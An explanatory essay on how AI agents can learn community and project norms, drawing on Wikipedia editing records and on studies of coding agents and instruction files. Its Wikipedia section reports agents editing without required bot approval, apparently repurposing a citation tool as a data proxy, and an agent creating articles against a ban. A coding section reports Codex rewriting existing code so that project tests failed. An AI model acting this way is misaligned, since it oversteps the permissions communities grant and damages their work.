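Wikipedia's records are much better evidence than Reddit's, where a removed comment usually leaves only a placeholder. A Wikipedia page's history normally keeps the reverted text and the names of the accounts that added and reverted it, so an agent can see exactly which words another editor objected to.

Talk pages and noticeboards record longer disputes, often with a closing statement that explains the result. In June 2026, editors banned Larry Sanger, known to many as a co-founder of Wikipedia. According to the closing statement, which The Signpost reproduces, editors generally agreed that Sanger had canvassed for support outside the site and was not there to build the encyclopedia constructively. It also records that milder sanctions had support but no consensus. Newcomers can learn from it how editors ranked the possible sanctions, which a policy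 page on canvassing couldn't show.

### A permitted edit that editors revert

Suppose a newcomer gives a composer's biography an infobox, the panel of basic facts in the corner of many articles. Every fact in it is correct and sourced. Wikipedia lets the editors of each article decide whether to include an infobox, so the newcomer has broken no stated rule. An hour later, another editor reverts the change with the comment "see talk".

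In this invented case, an agent could have consulted four kinds of record:

| Record | What the agent finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and guidelines | Nothing that requires or forbids an infobox here | Either outcome is possible |
| Twenty other biographies | Eighteen have an infobox | Editors will accept it |
| This article's edit history | Four people have added one, and three different editors reverted them | Editors will revert it |
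| Archived talk-page discussion | Five of seven editors preferred no infobox, because it would oversimplify the composer's nationality | Editors will revert it, for a reason that may still apply |

The other biographies are misleading because they show what is common across the encyclopedia, not what happened when people tried this edit on this page. The page's history does show that, and even four cases are fairly informative. If the agent starts with no view and adds one to the counts of both reverted and kept edits, four reverts in four attempts put the chance of another revert at (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%.

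The talk page adds the reason and the scope. The agent should record the rule as "editors of this article agreed not to have an infobox", with the date of the discussion. "Wikipedia discourages infoboxes" would be false and would lead the agent to omit them from articles where editors want them. The evidence would be weaker if one editor had made all four reverts and nobody had discussed them, since the reverts could reflect one person's taste.

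The agent could find this without reading everything. It could search the article's history for earlier versions with an infobox, then search the talk-page archive for "infobox".

### Predicting which policy editors will cite for deletion

Debates about deleting articles are especially useful because participants usually give a verdict and a reason, but they cover only some of the articles that editors delete. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) describes four routes to deletion. Speedy deletion handles clear cases such as vandalism and duplicate pages. Proposed deletion handles less obvious cases where nobody is likely to object, and a separate version of it covers biographies of living people that lack references. Editors debate the remaining cases, often over notability, Wikipedia's test of whether a subject merits an article. An agent that studied only these borderline cases would miss the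 articles that editors deleted without argument.

The result can also depend on who takes part. Researchers have long distinguished "inclusionists", who tend to vote to keep articles, from "deletionists", who tend to vote against them. Earlier research summarised in *WiDe-analysis* (2024) suggests that participants who are easier to identify tend to be more persuasive. Editors also don't always follow the rules for deletion. *Investigating Deletion in Wikipedia* (2013) found that too few new editors knew the notability guidelines, and too few of those deleting articles took the deletion guidelines seriously. An old deletion is therefore imperfect evidence that the article broke a rule.

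*Why Should This Article Be Deleted?* (2023) used deletion discussions from the English, German and Turkish Wikipedias to test whether a program can identify which policy a comment relies on. Editors often link to a policy when they comment, and the researchers used the first such link as the correct answer. They merged narrower rules into broader ones, so a comment citing the notability criteria for music counted as citing notability.

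To check the labels, the researchers annotated comments themselves. They matched the editor's stance, such as keep or delete, 88% of the time, but the editor's chosen policy only 55% of the time. Several policies can support the same objection; "blatant advertising", for example, could refer to promotion or to the subject's lack of notability. A program trained on the editors' labels might beat 55% by learning which policy they usually cite, but that matters less to a newcomer than the objection itself.

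In *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2025) tested a range of language models on similar tasks, using discussions from several wikis in three languages. Debates that ended in deletion were easier to predict than others. Showing the models each participant's own "keep", "delete" or "redirect" tag didn't always help, presumably because people hesitate or weigh both sides in their comments.

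These tests use comments from deletion debates, which already contain an objection, but an agent writing a new article has to anticipate objections from its draft. The tests also merge the notability rules under one label, which removes detail the agent would need. An agent writing about a band, for example, has to know which criteria for musicians the band fails to meet. The agent would do better to read debates about similar bands and note which sources persuaded editors to keep an article.

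### How language models apply the neutrality policy

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether giving a model Wikipedia's neutrality policy is enough for it to act like an editor. The study first appeared in 2024 and used ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral-Medium and GPT-4. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the way the models went wrong is still instructive.

The researchers used pairs of passages from Wikipedia's edit history between 2004 and 2019. Each pair contained a passage with language that an editor had considered biased and that editor's correction. In the first test, the models labelled passages as biased or neutral. The prompts defined neutrality in different ways, from a minimal definition to Wikipedia's full guidelines, and some included ten examples of editors' decisions on the same topic. The researchers tested each combination of model and prompt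 on 300 passages, half of them biased.

The highest accuracy was 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Neither the policy text nor the examples made a statistically significant difference for any model. The examples were chosen at random from the topic, which may be why they helped less than the closely matched precedents in Mazzoni and Failla's test on Reddit comments.

The models also applied different standards of neutrality. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the passages biased. Mistral-Medium made the opposite mistake and called too many neutral. In many errors, the model reacted to a single word. For example, when a passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, GPT-4 flagged it for stating an opinion as fact, although the writer had attributed the opinion to the advertisement.

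The score is low partly because the task is difficult. In earlier research, people recruited online identified the biased word in a Wikipedia edit only 37% of the time. The labels are also imperfect, because a passage counts as neutral if one editor corrected it, even if some bias remains.

In the second test, GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased passages under four sets of instructions. The researchers compared the words it removed with those the Wikipedia editor had removed, ignoring common words such as "the". They then calculated GPT-4's recall and precision, treating the editor's removals as the right answers.

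| Instructions to GPT-4 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the passage | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Rewrite it, changing only what is necessary | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Criticise the passage, then rewrite it | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Criticise it, then rewrite it, changing only what is necessary | 0.82 | 0.36 |

Overall, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that editors removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. Asking for restraint helped, but GPT-4 then missed more of the biased words. These percentages exclude GPT-4's additions, which made up most of its changes. It added about eight words per passage and removed about six, while editors added 1.4 and removed 2.4. In one case, the editor deleted only "unfortunately", while GPT-4 made many other changes as well.

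An editor who asks for a neutrality fix wants the biased wording removed and the rest left alone. Each further change gives volunteers something else to check against the sources, may alter an accurate claim, and overrides the original writer's choices. The norm covers how much to change as well as what to remove, so GPT-4 was misapplying it even when it removed every biased word. Before saving, an agent can compare its version with the original and check whether the reason it plans to give for the edit covers each difference.

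The low precision somewhat overstates the problem because the comparison counts only one editor's version as correct, and two good editors may correct the same sentence differently. The editor's version was also sometimes doubtful. For example, where an article said a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions, an editor changed the wording to "treats". GPT-4's "claims to treat" looks closer to the policy.

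In a further experiment, 147 general readers recruited online compared rewrites without knowing who had written them. They chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time, and usually as more fluent. Their preference doesn't make the extra changes acceptable to editors, who have to check them. Tuning an agent to please readers could therefore move it further from what the community accepts.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used several newer language models, including Claude and DeepSeek, to rate articles for neutrality, using a definition based on Wikipedia's. When the researchers reworded the prompt, 86% of the ratings stayed the same and 96% didn't flip between positive and negative. Newer models can thus rate neutrality consistently, but their ratings may still differ from editors' judgements. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in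 which an editor checked a model's findings, though the model was looking for errors rather than bias. The Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer had GPT-5 Thinking look for mistakes in each day's featured article for a month, and confirmed 38 of the 56 it suggested. Editors rate featured articles among the site's best, so finding 38 real errors is impressive, but a newcomer who acted on all 56 suggestions would have made up to 18 bad edits.

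### Where editors find that model text breaks policy

Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models in their own editing. Their experience ranged from about ten edits to more than 159,000. According to these editors, model text most often broke three policies:

- **Neutral point of view**, which governs tone and the balance between opposing views.
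- **Verifiability**, which requires that readers be able to check claims against reliable sources. One complaint was that model text came with no sources.
- **No original research**, which forbids conclusions that the sources don't themselves reach.

An agent can't detect all of these violations by rereading its prose. A sentence may break the second or third policy without any suspicious wording, so the agent has to open each source and compare it with the claim.

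Experienced editors knew how to bring model text into line with policy, and other editors responded well to their work. New editors relied on the models to fill gaps in their knowledge but hadn't yet acquired the skills to judge the output, and their work was rejected more often. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people gain by taking part and seldom write down. Reputation may also play a role, since editors may trust a familiar account more. Interviews with 16 people can't separate the two explanations, but an agent with a new account would be at a disadvantage under either.

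### The current rules on language models and bots

Wikipedia had no settled position on large language models when Zhou and colleagues did their interviews. English Wikipedia now has a guideline that prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided that a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under a separate guideline.

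*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion that led to this version, and that support was overwhelming. The previous guideline had banned only the creation of whole articles from scratch. The wording kept changing. On 23 March 2026, Adair quoted the first exception as allowing "refinements", but by 27 March the version quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allowed only "basic copyedits". An agent using a four-day-old copy could have made edits that were no longer allowed.

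The guideline also requires editors to have more than stylistic signs before they sanction someone, because some people write like language models. Some machine-written text may therefore stay up because nobody can show where it came from, so an agent shouldn't assume that such text is allowed.

Wikipedia also has a bot policy, which covers both fully automated editing and scripts that only assist a person. It requires bots to be harmless and useful, and to have approval, separate accounts and responsible operators. The Bot Approvals Group oversees bots and their approval on the community's behalf. An agent that corrects spelling without human involvement could break the bot policy even if it complied with every content policy.

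In March 2026, editors applied these rules to an agent called TomWikiAssist, which ran on Anthropic's Claude. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent created several articles, including a competent summary of the forecasting site Long Bets. Volunteers who review new pages recognised the style and raised the issue. The agent then disclosed what it was and promised to verify its content, but an editor blocked it. Writing new articles with a language model was already against the rules, so neither the agent's disclosure nor the article's quality could make the article acceptable.

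Editors disagreed about whether the bot rules covered AI agents. Some argued that the existing ban on "bot-like editing" already did. Others pointed out that the community usually worried about bots' speed and volume, whereas TomWikiAssist edited at a human pace. The bot policy refers to completely automated editing, which supports applying the rules to AI agents. But an agent that inferred the rule from past enforcement alone could easily have concluded that it covered only fast, high-volume editing, because the bots that editors had stopped before were mostly fast ones.

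### Unapproved edits by agents linked to OpenAI

On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the statement at length. Almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, or practice areas, and none were on pages visible to general readers. A few changed the settings of a citation tool. The Foundation believes these edits were meant to turn the tool into a proxy for fetching data from elsewhere, as *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) also reports.

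The bot approval rule was the one most clearly broken. The Foundation says that "none of those approvals were sought in these incidents". If the Foundation is right about the citation tool, those edits also broke the requirement that bots be harmless and useful.

The sandbox edits show how an agent could go wrong by copying others. Nobody objects when people make test edits in sandboxes, because sandboxes exist for that purpose. An agent that learned from their example would wrongly conclude that it could do the same. Human newcomers don't need bot approval, so the fact that others accept their edits doesn't show what an automated account may do. The agent has to find out how the community classifies it before deciding whose behaviour is relevant.

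The approval rule is on a public page, so no agent needed to infer it. The agents either didn't look for a written rule or disregarded it. The edits alone can't show which, and OpenAI didn't respond to a request for comment, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*. The citation-tool edits suggest that the agents may also have been using Wikipedia as a tool for some other task, without treating it as a community with rules. Better methods for inferring norms would not have helped if nothing prompted the agents to use them.

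TomWikiAssist is a clearer case of failing to follow written rules. The ban on creating articles with a language model was as public as the policies on civility, harassment and personal attacks, which the agent cited in a complaint after it was blocked. So it could find and apply written policy when it had a reason to.

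## Codebases: finding and following project conventions

Jinja is a Python library that fills in templates, such as a web page with a gap for the user's name. Templates can call filters, functions that transform a value. In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to add an option to Jinja's `groupby` filter that controls whether it is case-sensitive.

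The agent's patch passed all 171 functional checks. The agent had also written tests and updated the filter's documentation, including a note on the version in which the filter changed. But it hadn't added an entry to the changelog, the list of changes a project keeps for its users. Jinja's contribution guide requires an entry with every code change, so a maintainer would have had to request or write it. The task description didn't mention the changelog and the code worked without it, so nothing prompted the agent to look for the rule.

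In another test, no document stated the rule. The test involved Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, the units that language models read. The library's existing code catches an error caused by certain malformed characters, repairs the text and tries again. An agent added a way to process text in chunks but left the repair step out of the new code, which could fail on the same characters. The patch still passed all 18 functional checks. To avoid the mistake, the agent would have had to recognise that any code that encodes text needs the repair step.

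### How RepoNorm infers a project's norms

He et al. built RepoNorm to find a project's norms before a coding agent starts any task. For each norm, it records the rule, the files it covers, when it applies, and any exception. Language models interpret the project's files, while an ordinary program checks the models' quotations and keeps track of the evidence.

RepoNorm extracts stated rules from contribution guides, other documentation, configuration files and the scripts that run automatic checks. Suppose a guide says "For new tests, use pytest" (a Python testing tool). RepoNorm records the rule, where it applies (the test folder) and when it applies (when someone is writing a new test). In a separate step, a model checks whether the source supports each part. A version that also requires pytest for existing tests should fail this check, even if its quote from the guide is accurate.

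Unstated rules take more work. He and colleagues explain the process with Jinja filters that receive an empty list:

1. RepoNorm observes that `first`, which returns the first item in a list, and `random`, which picks an item at random, treat an empty list alike. Both return a special "undefined" value that stands for a missing result. It proposes that every filter that reduces a list to a single value should do the same.
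2. It defines the population of code on which to test this proposal, here all the functions in the file `src/jinja2/filters.py`. It inspects every function or, if there are too many, a sample chosen by a fixed procedure. A model labels each one as supporting the rule, contradicting it, irrelevant or unclear.
3. The filters `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` support the rule. But `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty piece of text. RepoNorm also notes that `min` and `max` share a helper function, so they don't count as two independent examples.
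4. It narrows the rule to filters that select an item from their input. `sum` and `join` combine items instead of selecting one, so they no longer contradict it. RepoNorm then checks the narrower rule against the code.
5. If a question remains, it searches the history in Git, the system that records each change to the code. Here it could ask whether the behaviour survived when developers moved a second version of these filters into the same file. It did, which suggests that they meant to keep it.
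6. It accepts the rule, rejects it or sets it aside for review. Accepted rules go into a folder of short pages organised by the part of the project they cover. An agent about to edit `filters.py` can look up that file and find the rule, its scope and the lines of code that support it.

Step 2 keeps RepoNorm from relying only on the examples that suggested the rule. Step 4 carries the usual risk of inventing an exception to fit the record, which RepoNorm limits by allowing only one narrowing in that step and one more revision during the final check. "Filters that select an item" is also a natural category, unlike "all filters except `sum` and `join`". But the same five filters support both versions of the rule, so the narrower one still needs to be tested on new examples.

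RepoNorm labels the empty-list rule "observed", rather than "required" or "recommended", because no document states it, so it may be only a regularity. The method looks at what developers wrote and kept, but doesn't check whether maintainers have rejected a patch for breaking the rule. Code reviews could show this, and He and colleagues mention another system, SWE-Shield, that extracts design constraints from reviews.

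### The Norm Compliance Rate

To test whether these pages help, He and colleagues built RepoNormBench, a set of 121 programming tasks from six Python projects. They identified 160 norms in the projects' documents, configuration, code and tests. An average of about eight norms apply to each task, and automated checks test whether a patch follows them.

The Norm Compliance Rate, or NCR, is the average share of applicable norms that a patch meets. For a group of norms s:

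NCR(s) = (1/N) × Σ Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Fᵢ)

Pᵢ is the number of the group's norms that the patch for task i meets, Fᵢ is the number it breaks, and N is the number of tasks with at least one decided norm. The calculation excludes norms that don't apply and norms that the checks leave undecided.

Suppose an agent adds an option to a command-line program, with these results:

| Norm | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
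| Write tests for new code | Contribution | Met |
| Add type annotations | Contribution | Met |
| Update the user guide | Contribution | Broken |
| Add a changelog entry | Contribution | Broken |
| Follow the project's formatting | Contribution | Undecided |
| Keep existing options working | Behavioural | Met |
| Report bad input in the usual way | Behavioural | Met |

The patch meets four of the six decided norms, so its overall rate is 4/(4 + 2), or 67%. Its contribution rate is 2/4, or 50%, and its behavioural rate is 2/2, or 100%. If a patch for another task falls under just one norm and breaks it, the overall NCR for the two tasks is the average of 67% and 0%, or 33%, although the agent met four of the seven norms. The measure also gives every norm within a task the same weight, so a missing changelog entry counts as much as a change that breaks other people's programs.

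### What RepoNorm changed

Three models attempted every task with and without RepoNorm's pages:

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution NCR | 33.8% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% |
| Behavioural NCR | 96.5% → 96.0% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 87.6% → 90.3% |
| Tasks that passed all functional tests | 59.5% → 68.6% | 44.6% → 52.1% | 30.6% → 36.4% |
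| Tasks that passed the tests and met every norm | 4 → 10 of 121 | 3 → 6 of 121 | 1 → 2 of 121 |

The agents already met most behavioural norms without help, probably because working code often has to follow them. RepoNorm mainly improved compliance with contribution norms, which cover tests, documentation, changelogs, notes in the code about changes, style and type annotations. CodeWiki's generated documentation, which explains how each project works, had little effect on compliance with these norms and left Qwen slightly worse. Agents apparently benefit more from a list of what contributors must do than from an explanation of the code.

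The increase from 4 to 10 fully successful tasks is weaker evidence. Its p-value is 0.031, the probability that six coin tosses all land the same way, so RepoNorm must have gained six tasks and lost none. But He and colleagues made 12 such comparisons, and one of them could easily have a p-value this low by chance. Corrected for the number of comparisons, the p-value is 0.375, far from significant. None of the improvements in functional success was significant either.

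Even with RepoNorm, few tasks ended with a patch that met every norm, partly because that standard is strict. If a patch falls under eight norms and has an independent 73% chance of meeting each, it will meet all eight only 8% of the time.

The pages RepoNorm gave the agents also missed many of the rules, fully covering only 35 of the 160 norms and partly covering another 28. They were fairly accurate, with 258 of 300 sampled entries (86%) correct in every detail. When an automated reviewer accepted more of the uncertain candidates, full coverage rose to 84 norms and accuracy fell to 75%, but He and colleagues didn't test whether agents did better with the larger set. They might, since a missed obligation often does more harm than a superfluous one, but more wrong rules would also waste effort and could lead an agent to change code that was fine.

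The documentation results need some caution because the checks test only whether the right document changed, and they passed 39 patches with deliberately misleading documentation. RepoNorm's improvement remained when the researchers excluded documentation norms. But each model attempted each task only once per condition, and none of the three is among the strongest models. RepoNorm took about nine minutes to prepare each set of pages, and agents that had them used about a third more tokens.

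### How agents follow existing code

Even without a system like RepoNorm, coding agents pick up some conventions from the code around them. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,625 trials testing which code an agent copies and what makes it stop. The trials used four agents, two running Claude models and two running GPT models.

Most of the trials took place in a small web application for managing tasks and projects, with three files for each. The agents had to add a function that returned a single task, and they could write it in different ways that all worked. For example, it could return the task's ID as a number or as text. The trials covered six such choices, and the tests accepted either option in each.

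With the six files removed, agents chose the same option in each pair in 359 of 360 trials. When all six files used the opposite option, agents used that option instead, also in 359 of 360 trials. The researchers had told them to follow the existing code's conventions, so this shows what agents copy when asked to fit in, but not that they would look for conventions unprompted.

Next, the researchers varied how many files used a designated alternative, changing either the task files or the project files but not both.

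| Files using the alternative | Agents adopting it when these were task files | Agents adopting it when these were project files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| One of three | 21% | 0% |
| Two of three | 49% | 0% |
| All three | 96% | 4% |

In all 45 trials where project files returned IDs as text, Claude Sonnet had those files in view. In 22 of those trials, it discussed the conflict between the project files and the task files but still followed the task files.

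An agent's choice could depend more on which task files used the alternative than on how many did. When two files returned IDs as text, one GPT agent did the same in all 15 trials if those files updated and listed tasks, but in none if they created and updated tasks. The listing file may have been influential because it also returns tasks without changing them, but the researchers didn't establish the reason.

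Agents also usually followed nearby code in four public projects. They matched its error handling in all 945 working patches that the researchers could classify. They were less consistent about whether to wrap a response in an outer layer, matching nearby code in 355 of 417 working patches. In 30 trials on one project, Claude Sonnet never used the wrapper, although the nearby code did.

Copying the nearest code is often sensible, since a component may have its own conventions, but it can also spread a mistake. If a project uses text IDs everywhere except in one old component with numeric IDs, an agent that copies the code there will add another numeric ID. No maintainer reviewed the patches in these experiments, so neither option was a house rule. The agents were copying a pattern, and their choices don't show whether they could tell a pattern from a rule.

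### Written rules against existing code

Zhu and colleagues then asked for an option that none of the existing files used. Agents succeeded in 59 of 60 trials when the task description stated a rule and said it took precedence over existing code. They succeeded in 38 of 60 when the description only showed a line of code with the option. They succeeded in all 60 when the description included both, and in none when it included neither.

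The failures with examples all came from Claude Sonnet. It ignored the example in all 15 trials about text IDs, while the GPT agent followed its examples every time. An example doesn't make clear whether it replaces the old pattern or shows one option. The written rule made this clear by stating its priority, so the experiment can't show whether a rule without that statement would have done as well.

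People often advise giving agents examples. Stack Overflow's *Building shared coding guidelines for AI (and people too)* recommends showing both correct and incorrect code for each guideline and explaining the reasons for it. Examples can make a rule clearer, but if the surrounding code contradicts them, the guideline should specify whether to follow the examples or the code.

### Why agents miss duties that nearby code doesn't show

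An agent that adds a filter to Jinja will probably read other filters to see how they work. Imitating their names, arguments and error handling helps it write code that runs. But it can't tell from the filters that each change to them came with an entry in the separate changelog file, and leaving out the entry doesn't cause an error.

This would explain why agents without added guidance met far fewer contribution norms than behavioural ones in RepoNormBench. The division isn't perfect, because contribution norms include style and type annotations, which agents can see in nearby code. The Tiktoken case is an exception in the other direction, since the repair step was visible and had a comment explaining it.

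Git can reveal some of the missing duties because it records which files changed together in each commit. Suppose 18 of the last 20 commits that altered a filter also altered the changelog. An agent that checked this before finishing would have good reason to look for a rule, or to add a changelog entry even if it found none. RepoNorm wouldn't discover a duty this way because it uses history only to answer questions about rules it has already proposed.

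Other duties leave no trace even in the history. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, extracted 8,726 explicit, practical instructions from files that projects had written for coding agents. A language model classified about a quarter of them as impossible to verify from the resulting files, and a manual check of a sample put the share closer to half. For example, an agent may be told to run the linter, a program that looks for faults in code, but clean code doesn't show whether anyone ran it.

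People pick up a project's unwritten conventions from colleagues and from time spent in the code. Greg Foster of the software company Graphite, quoted by Stack Overflow, describes engineers as "implicitly absorbing the context of the code base" while they write. An agent that starts each task afresh doesn't accumulate this knowledge. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study that observed 19 developers and found that agents' lack of this knowledge was the main barrier to using them effectively.

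### Instruction files for coding agents

Many projects now write some of this knowledge down in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex load these files automatically when they start work. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in October 2026. It found at least one of the two files in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 projects with the most stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The share was 40.8% for TypeScript projects but only 13.0% for C projects. An agent joining a project will therefore often find neither file and have to rely on the contribution guide, the code and the history.

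The median set of instructions was 818 words long, and 98.2% of sets contained at least one rule. These were among the commonest subjects:

| Subject | Share of projects' instructions with a rule on it |
|---|---|
| Code conventions and quality | 74.4% |
| Building and delivering the software | 72.6% |
| How the agent should work and behave | 67.3% |
| Checking work before declaring it finished | 49.7% |
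| Writing tests | 48.2% |

These figures are approximate because language models classified the statements, and a human reviewer agreed with their choice of broad subject only about half the time. Many of the rules concern duties that an agent couldn't learn from the code. Of the files with rules on describing a pull request, 27.2% included a request for a test plan or other evidence of testing. Some also had rules on disclosing AI use, which projects disagree about.

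About 74% of the instructions gave no reason, which makes it harder for an agent to work out exceptions. "Don't edit this folder" might mean that a program regenerates its contents, in which case the agent should edit the program's input instead. It might also mean that another team owns the folder and the agent should ask them first.

Instruction files don't always record what maintainers decided. Zarzycki found signs that about a third of the projects' instructions contained generated or borrowed text, or that an AI tool had been involved in creating the file. In 11.5% of cases, the text included the standard opening line that Claude Code writes when asked to draft the file. A maintainer may have checked every line of such a draft, or none. An agent that finds a surprising rule in one could look in Git to see who added it and whether anyone has revised it since.

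### How reliably agents follow these files

Zhu and colleagues moved their written rule from the task description into the instruction file, and agents followed it in all 60 trials. In the four public projects, agents succeeded in 117 of 120 trials with the rule and in none without it. But the rule covered only one choice in one piece of code, which made it easy to remember.

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tried a rule that agents had to keep applying. They added one line to the end of real instruction files from ten projects, requiring the comment "# @tracked" under the first line of every Python function that the agent added or changed. A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment. The researchers worded the rule in four ways:

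| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment…" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function, add…" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without…" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Even the best result is well below Zhu and colleagues' near-perfect scores. The two models on the right, which anyone can download, hardly followed the rule. They ran in different software from the Claude models, which may partly explain their poor results.

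Giving a reason for the rule helped one model and hurt another, but the test involved no exceptions, so it couldn't show whether a reason helps an agent recognise one. Wording the rule with "if" made it less effective for the three models whose results varied significantly with wording. That is a problem when stating a rule's scope precisely, as RepoNorm does. Filing a rule under the folder it covers might help, because the agent would read it only when it applies and the wording could stay direct. The experiment tested only one sentence of each kind, so something else about the wording may have made the difference.

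Evidence from everyday development is also mixed. Voria and colleagues compared instruction files with 6,541 commits that agents made in 268 projects. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never. This split may be smaller than it looks, because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%.

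### When the file is out of date

An agent can also follow an instruction file too faithfully. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify Python's `print` command for reporting progress, although the project had since moved to a logging system. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project.

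The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 final reports but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to agents receiving the file as an instruction but the code as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. The same ranking places an outdated line in the file above the code.

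The researchers then added one sentence to the user's personal instructions that told the agent to follow existing code when the documentation disagreed with it, and to report any conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting existing code. This fits the explanation, since the agent now had an instruction to prefer the code.

The sentence would give the wrong result in a project that has just adopted a new convention, because the file would be right and the code out of date, as in Zhu and colleagues' trials of written rules. Before deciding, an agent could use Git to check whether the line in the file is newer than the code that contradicts it. It should also consider whether the line is a description or a rule. Xu and Wu point out that "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, so an agent can check it against the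 code. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, which an agent can't refute by looking at existing code.

### Whether instruction files improve the work

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with and without instruction files. It used 300 tasks from 11 well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had written such files. An agent succeeded at a task if its code passed all the tests.

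Agents generally followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a package-management tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But files written by developers raised the success rate by only 2.4 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant. Files generated by language models raised costs by 20–23% and lowered the success rate slightly, though that drop was also not significant. Overviews of the project's structure didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

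A smaller study by Khatri (2026), *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, offers an explanation. In 288 runs on three projects, instruction files made no measurable difference to whether the code passed. Khatri examined the near misses and found that the agents had usually made a programming mistake, such as a faulty optimisation, that no information about the project would have prevented. The study used at most 17 tasks, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But a warning in one project's file that the full test suite took over 20 minutes may have led Claude Code to run the suite less often, 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7.

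Both studies measured success with functional tests, which the Jinja patch also passed. A file that led an agent to write the changelog entry wouldn't have changed the agent's score. The finding that instruction files don't consistently improve task success is therefore compatible with RepoNorm's improvement in following contribution norms. A maintainer who wants agents to follow the project's conventions has more reason to write such a file than one who only wants more of the agents' code to work.

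Meta (2026), describing its own engineering work, argues that research on famous public projects understates the value of these files, because projects such as Django and matplotlib are already in models' training data and a file about them is redundant. Meta's agents were working on a private data system of more than 4,100 files that was not in any model's training data. It contained dozens of values marked "deprecated" that must stay because older data still depends on them. An agent cleaning up the code would naturally delete them. In another part of the system, two modes use different names for the same field, and confusing them produces wrong results without any error message.

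Meta had more than 50 specialised agents read the code and write 59 short guides. In preliminary tests on six tasks, agents with the guides used about 40% fewer tool calls. The result is encouraging, but it only measures effort and comes from the company that built the system. Meta didn't report how often agents broke the unwritten rules with and without the guides.

The objection is only partly right about the earlier research. Gloaguen and colleagues tested agents on 12 lesser-known projects, and instruction files made no significant difference there either. Results also didn't differ consistently between tasks from before and after each model's training cutoff. But those projects were public, and most had other documentation. When the researchers deleted that documentation for three of the agents, generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average. This supports Meta's broader point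 that a file is more useful when the agent can't easily find the same information elsewhere.

Meta describes the guides as recording knowledge that had existed only in engineers' heads, but its agents wrote them by reading the code and its comments. Much of the information must therefore have been in the repository already, and the guides saved later agents from having to find it again. The guides would still lack rules that exist only in people's heads. An agent could read all 4,100 files without learning, for instance, that one team expects a message before anyone changes its configuration.

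## Workplaces: learning how a team expects things to be done

Colleagues know about many expectations that no file records, such as that team's wish for a message before anyone changes its configuration. According to *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing such knowledge within organisations, people are often too busy to explain what they know, and remote teams have fewer of the informal conversations that used to spread it. The paper attributes only a small part of the problem to deliberate secrecy.

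*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when an agent joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company. The agent had its own account and could read whatever chats and documents a team gave it. It also filed bugs, scheduled meetings and commented on documents without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. All the authors work at Google and some built the agent, although the developers took no part in the interviews.

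### How workplaces differ from public communities

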